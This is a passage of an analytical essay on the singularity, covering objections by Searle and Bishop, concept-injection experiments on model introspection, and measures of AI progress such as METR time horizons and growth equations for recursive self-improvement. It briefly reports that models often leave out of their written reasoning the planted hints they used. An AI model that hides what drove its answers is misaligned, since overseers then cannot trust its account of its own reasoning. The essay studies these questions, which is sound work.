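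When commentators in the symposium raised embodiment and culture, Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI system a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings, though simulation would take more computing power. If bodies matter as much as Dreyfus thought, machines without them would do badly at nursing or carpentry but have less trouble with AI research, which is largely writing code and running experiments on computers. An explosion in design ability could therefore begin even if the machines remained poor at much else.

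The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. He matches one set of shapes to another, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules does nothing more than Searle does, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person understands Chinese although no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. Philosophers still disagree, but the singularity does not depend on the answer, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If the room answered questions about chip design equally well,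 it could contribute to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's behavioural definition of intelligence is therefore enough for his argument, since he expects apparently superintelligent outputs to transform the world in any case.

Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, uses the arguments of Searle and Penrose against the singularity and adds one about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. On any one occasion, the program goes through a fixed series of states. A rock also goes through a series of physical states, and each of these can be paired with a state of the program. The rock has then run the same program in the same sense, so it should be conscious too, and so should a cup of tea. Bishop rejects this conclusion, and with it the idea that computation can produce consciousness.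 The usual reply is that the pairing covers only what happened. If the robot's camera had seen something else, the program would have gone into different states, but nothing in the rock would have changed to match.

Bishop concludes from these arguments that there will always be a "humanity gap", in which a person working with AI is more powerful than the AI alone. Only Penrose's argument could support this conclusion, because the arguments about consciousness and understanding set no limit on how well a machine performs. Bishop himself expects computers to keep getting better at particular tasks, such as driving and weather forecasting.

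Bishop also argues that a machine unable to form its own goals would have no reason to subjugate people unless its designers programmed it to. But a machine can pursue a goal it did not choose, and an AI company would readily give it the goal of building a better model. One of Bishop's own examples shows that a runaway process requires little reflection. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they raised the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print scholarly book, to more than $23 million.

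### What experiments on introspection have found

Most experiments on reflectivity in language models test self-report. Asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because it can imitate the many descriptions of human thought in its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting a known "thought" into the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released this work in 2025.

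Lindsey recorded the activity inside Claude as it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words. This left a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer that named the concept and reported an injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the injection from its own text.

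With 50 concepts and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions it would normally answer with no. Some of the failures were strange. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

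In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer. The model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern representing "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. Their accuracy at naming the concept was much lower, at most 13.9 per cent for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude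 that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but mostly guess what it was. The detection results also need some caution, because at one setting the injections also led Qwen to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

It is also unclear whether the models detect a change to their internal state or just anything odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections. Even when they were given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever a network's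 activity exceeds a threshold could be right very often without any self-monitoring.

Detection does seem to rely on a real internal mechanism, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to an injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "No". Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported injections about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, false alarms almost disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A small trained addition to Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the addition's training. These findings are compatible with the criticism by Singh and colleagues, since the mechanism could be a general anomaly detector.

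The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing.

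Models score much higher on an easier task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked it which one had been changed. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, without any assistant training, was right 89.6 per cent of the time at the best setting, but only 37.7 per cent when the change came a few layers later. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 99.1 per cent. It scored 37.2 per cent on an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that such a change leaves an easily found trace, so a model that locates it need not have broad access to its own workings.

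The best evidence that some reports reflect a model's actual processing comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers identified a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word the model might say. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and before it answered they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The same patterns play a part in reasoning. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 after the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic does not claim that this makes Claude conscious.

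Models do worse at other kinds of self-report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a test in which models inferred their own "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. A different model, given the same prompt and text, inferred it just as well. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, models that used hints planted in a question mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

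None of these experiments tests whether a model understands its own design. Even a model that detected every injected word would have to read the code and run experiments, as human researchers do, to find out how to change its training so that the next model reasoned better.

### Why automation forecasts need none of these abilities

An automation forecast requires even less, because the machines don't have to design better machines. Software that takes over a firm's invoices has to enter them correctly and cost less than a bookkeeper. It doesn't have to describe its internal states, understand its own code or consider whether bookkeeping is worthwhile. It would still do the work even if Searle and Bishop were right about understanding and consciousness.

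Customers may care more than employers do about whether a machine reflects on itself. Some people might refuse a machine as a therapist or a priest, however well it performed, because they want to talk to someone who understands them. That would slow automation in those occupations. But a forecaster can use surveys and sales to find out how many people feel this way, without first settling whether machines have minds.

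## What is supposed to grow, and how it could be measured

Intelligence, the quantity that is supposed to explode, has no agreed unit. Hutter found that he had to define intelligence more carefully before he could say what an intelligence explosion would be. Thorstad accepts the concept for the sake of argument. But he asks for a clearer definition when he considers the claim that machines have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which nobody can check without knowing what to count.

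### Whether intelligence is one quantity

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence, called *g*, while critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, the pattern may not extend to machines, since a pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

Thorstad attributes doubts about general intelligence to two contributors to the 2012 symposium, Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Their main arguments seem to have been about other things, since Chalmers, in his reply, discusses Prinz's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation and Nunn's emphasis on culture. But *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's summary of the symposium, reports Nunn's view that intelligence is hard to define because information depends on its context.

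Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, rejecting the assumption that all intelligent beings fit, even roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. Drawing that line would require listing every kind of task, deciding how much each one counts and combining the scores, and other equally reasonable choices would give a different order. They point out that without a single order, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially.

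Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in dealing with people, while a person scores 60 in both. If mathematics makes up 70 per cent of the total, the machine scores 72 overall and the person 60. If it makes up 30 per cent, the machine scores only 48. But a later machine that scores 95 and 80 would beat the person under any weighting. A machine could likewise be better than people at everything they care about, yet it would still be unclear what "ten times as intelligent" meant. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about how fast intelligence is growing than against the claim that machines will surpass people.

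The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in the symposium that any measure people devise will be centred on people. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. This is a good argument for the explosion's importance, but it leaves open which measure to use.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds two views of intelligence in AI research, one that it is a single universal capacity and another that it is many capacities that depend on context. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that might apply to both people and machines. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much experience it needs and how far the new tasks differ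 from the old. If two systems reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal.

Under Chollet's definition, a company that made its models more capable only by training them on more data would not have made them more intelligent. Machines' abilities could therefore grow explosively without an explosion in intelligence. The definition also does not settle how to weight different tasks, because somebody still has to choose them. It is also unclear how to count the "experience" that evolution built into the human brain when comparing people with machines.

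### Chalmers's capacities G and H

Chalmers offered a way round the problem in 2010 by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument uses two capacities. G is an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and H is an ability that people care about. The argument needs three assumptions:

1. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
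2. The proportionality thesis holds for G, so a system with 10 per cent more G than another can build one with at least 10 per cent more G than the other can.
3. For any level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees it.

The first two assumptions imply that G grows from one generation to the next, as intelligence does in the original argument, and the third implies that H rises as G does. Suppose that a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows by 10 per cent a generation, that takes 73 generations.

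Chalmers concludes that G will explode and H with it, but the third assumption is too weak to support the claim about H. It implies that H will eventually reach any level, but not that it will do so quickly. If every tenfold increase in G added only one point to H, H would rise steadily by about one point every 24 generations while G grew exponentially.

Most abilities could not serve as G. AlphaZero plays chess far better than its designers, but being good at chess does not help it build a better chess program. Chalmers suggests programming ability, which is a better candidate because AI systems are partly made of code. Even so, a better programmer builds a better AI programmer only if the code limits the result, rather than the data or the computing power. Skill at AI research as a whole comes closer, but it combines choosing experiments, designing the training and writing code, so the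 problem of weights returns on a smaller scale.

Chalmers suggests a specific reasoning ability for H. His list of abilities that people care about also includes doing science, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Few of these amplify themselves. He thinks greater design ability is more likely to improve scientific ability than happiness, though better designers might become better at creating happy systems if they chose to.

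This restatement no longer requires one general intelligence, but it still requires a scale. The second assumption compares percentages, while Chalmers's formal definition requires a measure only to put systems in the right order. The machines in the earlier example score 100, 110, 115.5 and 118.4, in a series that never reaches 122. Relabelling them 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 would preserve their order, but their scores would now grow by 10 per cent a generation for ever. Chalmers therefore accepts only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. Those intuitions may rank a person above a mouse, but they hardly settle what percentage more intelligent the person is.

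### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Chess has an established measure of strength, the Elo rating, but it doesn't settle how fast machines have improved. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every ten years. Its rating rises linearly, giving it a lead of 1,200 points after thirty years, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1. Both descriptions are correct because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Ord warns that when papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may come only from the choice of scale.

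The same problem affects the claim that growth is accelerating. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it equals a rise from 2 to 3. Forecasters usually mean relative growth. Suppose a capability score goes from 2 to 16, 512 and 65,536 in successive years. It multiplies by 8, then 32, then 128, so it grows faster than any exponential. The score's base-2 logarithm goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, multiplying by 4, then 2.25, then 1.78, so relative growth is slowing down on the logarithmic scale.

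Ord shows that a singularity, in the mathematical sense of reaching infinity at a finite date, is more robust to a change of scale. Suppose a score passes 10 after one year, 100 six months later and 1,000 three months after that, with each further tenfold rise taking half as long as the one before. The waits add up to two years, so the score passes every finite level within that time. Its base-10 logarithm passes 1, 2 and 3 on the same dates, so it also passes every finite level within two years.

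Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Similar measures all give the same answer about whether growth is singular. But researchers asking only whether growth is faster than exponential have to defend their choice of scale, which is awkward for forecasters because few of them expect a real infinity.

### Infinities that come from the measure

Some measures differ so much that one can go to infinity while another stops at a finite number. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its one-hour tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by two percentage points a year.

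| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the same kind of curve as the 1960 prediction of an infinite population in 2026. It reaches infinity on schedule, but nothing dramatic happens. The system improved by the same amount every year until it stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

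Ord compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, may have a similar weakness. It is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computing needed for the same result doubles effective compute. Unlike intelligence, it has a clear unit and meaningful ratios. But Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and their performance may level off on other problems.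 Thorstad argues that ability grows more slowly than computing power.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of general AI capability, expressed in hours and minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it.

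METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent, usually six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

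The test can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still its latest update in early September. The long tasks are also the least well measured, as METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Statistical choices make a smaller difference. METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50 per cent horizon by 10 to 15 per cent.

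From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative work. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so its growth is unlikely to shorten the self-improvement loop in the way a singularity requires.

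On METR's fitted curve, a model could have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 per cent of one-minute tasks, and its odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles, so that its success rate reaches 50 per cent after ten doublings. Its horizon is then 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. A second model also starts at 90 per cent but takes twenty doublings to reach 50 per cent. Its horizon is about two years, although its success rate on one-hour tasks is only 82 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the first model. A third model that succeeded at 90 per cent of tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50 per cent.

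In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor cites the trend in this slope as a reason to think the horizon could plausibly reach infinity at a finite date, but warns that the slope is too noisy to extrapolate by itself.

The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs. If price is a fair guide to working time, longer jobs were no harder for the model, and a time horizon has little meaning there.

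### Tasks, hours, jobs and wages

An eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. METR's human testers come to each task without knowing the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and less definite standards. The agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

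Automation forecasts use more familiar quantities, such as hours of work and numbers of employees. Twenty hours is twice ten hours, and employees can be counted without a theory of intelligence. The share of work that machines do cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a forecast of that share cannot grow without limit. These units still cause problems in practice.

Tasks have no natural size, so the share of a job that software has automated depends on how the job is divided into tasks. Suppose a list of a bookkeeper's work has ten tasks, including entering invoices. Software that enters invoices has automated 10 per cent of them. If somebody splits that task into opening, checking and typing, the same software has automated 3 tasks out of 12, or 25 per cent. Measures of an occupation's exposure to AI depend on lists of this kind.

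Counting hours avoids this problem, because the invoices take up 40 per cent of the bookkeeper's week no matter how anyone divides them into tasks. But employers rarely record time by task, and the hours saved are hard to count if the bookkeeper now spends part of the week correcting the software. Jobs are easier to count, but their number may not change when machines take over part of the work.

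Average wages can even rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm pays five workers £20 an hour and five others £40, an average of £30. If machines replace four of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to about £36.67, although nobody has had a pay rise. To find out how automation affected pay, researchers have to follow the same workers over time, including those who left.

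Output per hour of human work, a common measure of productivity, can become infinite, much as in Ord's example. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 invoices a week, first with 100 hours of human work, then with 10, then with 1. Its output per human hour rises from 10 invoices to 100 and then 1,000. When the firm no longer needs any human work, the figure becomes infinite, even though the firm still processes 1,000 invoices a week.

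## When self-improvement speeds up and when it runs to infinity

Even with an agreed scale for AI capability, a forecaster still has to make a consistent claim about how the score will grow. "Faster and faster" could mean a larger gain in points each year, a larger percentage gain each year, or growth to infinity by a fixed date. A few equations are enough to distinguish these predictions.

### The growth exponent

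Most models of self-improvement assume that the speed at which AI improves depends on how good it already is. The simplest version is:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every month, however capable the system is. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which is exponential growth. If p is 2, a system twice as capable improves four times as fast.

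In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 1/18 per month, so every row begins with growth of about 5.6 per cent a month.

| Exponent p | Doubled | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 13.5 years | About 1,500 years | Never |
| 1/2 | 14.9 months | 6.5 years | 92 years | Never |
| 1 | 12.5 months | 3.5 years | 10.4 years | Never |
| 2 | 9 months | 16.2 months | 17.98 months | 18 months |

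With an exponent of 2, A equals 18 divided by the number of months remaining until month 18. A reaches 2 after 9 months and 10 after 16.2 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and at month 18 the formula divides by zero. Bostrom's illustration of an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad reports it, also ends at 18 months, but its first doubling takes 7.5 months.

Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, though the date may be a long way off. With the same starting capability and the same k, it is 9 months away for an exponent of 3, 15 years away for 1.1 and 150 years away for 1.01. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that if capability always grows at least as fast as the equation requires, it reaches infinity no later than the date the equation gives. If the exponent is 1 or less and k stays within some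 limit, capability never reaches infinity.

How fast the world will change depends on k as well as the exponent. Thorstad points out that a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slow for an explosion. If it doubled every week, its growth would still be exponential, but it would need only ten weeks.

### Where the exponent comes from

To explain why p should have one value and not another, several recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

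dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given amount of computing power can do. The other symbols are:

- L, the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta), a constant for how productive each researcher is. It has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate others' work.
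- β (beta), which is above 0 and measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the technology improves.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is below 1, so progress falls short of exponential growth. The position changes when the researchers are themselves AI systems. If a company uses computing power C to run them, the amount of research labour is C multiplied by A, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same computers. Putting L = CA into the equation gives:

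dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so p is 1.3. Each time efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by about 23 per cent. If β is 1 instead, p is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent with each doubling. Researchers often express the same condition through the returns to research, r = λ/β. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The loop sustains an explosion if r is above 1.

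The derivation holds computing power fixed. If a company keeps buying computers, efficiency can grow exponentially even when p is below 1. Jones's original model worked this way, with a growing population supplying more and more researchers. An exponential trend in AI progress is therefore weak evidence that the loop could sustain itself, since the trend might end when the company stops buying computers.

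Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds research tasks that only people can do. An explosion then requires both efficiency to rise fast enough and AI to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli defines an explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate while the numbers of people and computers stay fixed. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations based on recent data. In this model, the conditions for an explosion are exactly those for reaching infinity at a finite date.

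### Faster than exponential but always finite

The two conditions coincide because the equation raises A to a power. Ord shows that one condition can hold without the other when the speed of improvement depends on A in some other way.

His test is to add up the time A needs for each small gain, from the starting level to infinity. Each gain takes its size divided by the speed at which A is rising. In the example with an exponent of 2, A takes 16.2 months to go from 1 to 10, 1.62 months to go from 10 to 100, 0.162 months to go from 100 to 1,000, and so on, so it reaches infinity in 18 months. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold rise takes 41.4 months, so the total has no limit. In general, growth at speed f(A) is singular if f(A) stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite.

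Now suppose that the speed is proportional to A log A. This is slightly more than A but, once A is large, less than A raised to any power above 1. If A starts at 10 and the constant is chosen to suit, the number of zeros in A doubles every year:

| Year | A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 followed by 1,024 zeros |

The first tenfold rise in A takes a year, the next seven months and the one after that five months, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. But doubling the number of zeros in A always takes another year, so the times add up without limit and A is finite on any date.

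AI research might follow such an equation if each of A researchers benefited slightly from the others' work, so that each researcher's output grew with the logarithm of A. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

A small change can alter the result. If A grows at a rate proportional to A times the *square* of its logarithm, it reaches infinity at a finite date. A little duplicated effort could push growth back below exponential. Ord admits that this narrow range between exponential and singular growth would be only a curiosity if AI improved continuously.

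### Progress in rounds

AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, the model helps to design its successor, and the successor contributes nothing until it is ready. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI, a step can last months or years. Ord calls its length the generation time.

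Suppose each round of self-improvement takes six months and adds A squared to capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in two years, and passes three million six months later. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after six months, when capability in the step-by-step version is only 2. The step-by-step version never reaches infinity, even if each round adds far more than A squared, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

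Doubling times can be misleading. In this example, the average time A takes to double falls from 6 months in the first round to 3.8, 2.1 and 1.1 months in the next three, and it continues towards zero. A forecaster who saw only those figures might extrapolate to a date when A becomes infinite, but A stays finite at every date because each round still lasts six months.

Self-improvement can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter. The best-known example is a speed explosion, usually credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems design computer chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. Running on the new chips, the same systems work twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year. The next two doublings take six months and three months, and the times keep halving. Together they add up to four years, by which point the chips' speed has passed every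 finite value.

That version simplifies the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that people kept adding artificial researchers to the human ones. Its equations reached infinity after about 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent on the machines. Both versions assume that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, although improving chips has taken more and more work.

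Ord's theorem states exactly when progress in rounds is singular. It has two conditions:

1. The generation times, added up over an endless series of rounds, have a finite total.
2. The gains in capability, added up over the same rounds, have no limit.

Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord calls the first the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time.

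The total time can stay finite even if the generation time does not halve each round. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it is enough for the machines in round *n* to be *n*² times as fast as those in the first. If the first round takes two years, the second takes six months, the third takes less than three months, and all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

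In Chalmers's argument, each machine is only 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. Intelligence grows exponentially if every generation takes a year, but it reaches infinity within two years if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers's induction alone therefore cannot show whether growth is exponential or singular.

Singular growth is not necessarily fast. Ord contrasts two processes that both start with A equal to 1. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. In the second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/*n* to A. In the first process, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after about two years it is a number with 620 digits. This process is not singular, because its rounds do not shorten quickly enough. The second process is singular, but A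 is only about 500 after a hundred years, and it goes to infinity some seven months later. Over the next ten years, the first process would be far more worrying.

Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Floors and ceilings

Solomonoff did not take the infinity in his equations literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down, and he predicted only that the community of computer scientists, most of them artificial, would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. Ord likewise defends singular models as approximations. A hyperbola can describe a rise through many orders of magnitude better than an exponential does, and help to explain it, even if it fails before the date when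 it reaches infinity. Biologists similarly use exponential growth to describe bacteria in a dish, although they know the food will run out.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same.

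Suppose that no round in the speed explosion can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. At the end of the fourth year, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, the chips are 64 times their starting speed. They then get about 4,000 times faster every year. With the one-month minimum, speed grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would be only linear once rounds reached that minimum.

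Capability may also have a ceiling. The standard way to model this is to subtract a term that starts very small:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, the second term slows growth by only 1 per cent, and the curve looks exponential. When A is half of K, growth is half as fast as it would otherwise be, and at K it stops. Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe an explosion in four phases:

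1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase resembles the approach to a singularity, and it ends well before the date at which capability would become infinite. This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. Capability could also start levelling off before the rounds become very short, in which case the third phase might hardly occur.

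The singularity forecast doesn't require self-improvement to run to infinity, only to continue far beyond human ability. Many writers assume that an intelligence explosion would continue up to the limits of intelligence itself, but Ord lists several places where it might stop sooner, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. A design might also become too complicated for the systems built on it to improve. If progress levelled off slightly above the best human researchers, self-improvement would have accelerated for a time without producing superintelligence.

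Jafari and colleagues calculate how power supplies, cooling and memory restrict growth, and propose that operators deliberately cap power or computing. If the cap keeps the growth rate from rising above some maximum, the equations can no longer reach infinity, though growth at that maximum rate might still be uncomfortably fast.

### The population formula that reached its infinite date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's 1960 forecast of world population shows that a hyperbola can fit the past well and still fail as a forecast. They used 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average and had a growth exponent very close to 2, as in the worked example. In round numbers, it put the population at 179 billion divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026.

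They also proposed a mechanism. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming the dangers of nature, and would therefore grow faster. This feedback loop is much like the one in AI research, except that it depends on more people instead of more capable machines.

In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the choice of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

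The formula then did well for decades on data that its inventors had never seen. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date when the formula gives an infinite population. The formula began to lose accuracy at about that time.

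The forecast failed because the doubling times stopped shrinking. On a hyperbola of this kind, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that the population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two billion, and 48 years to reach four billion in 1974. The next doubling should have taken about 24 years, but it took another 48. The population reached eight billion in 2022, when the formula gives about 40 billion. Even if the infinite date is moved to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, the formula still puts more than 30 billion people on Earth today.

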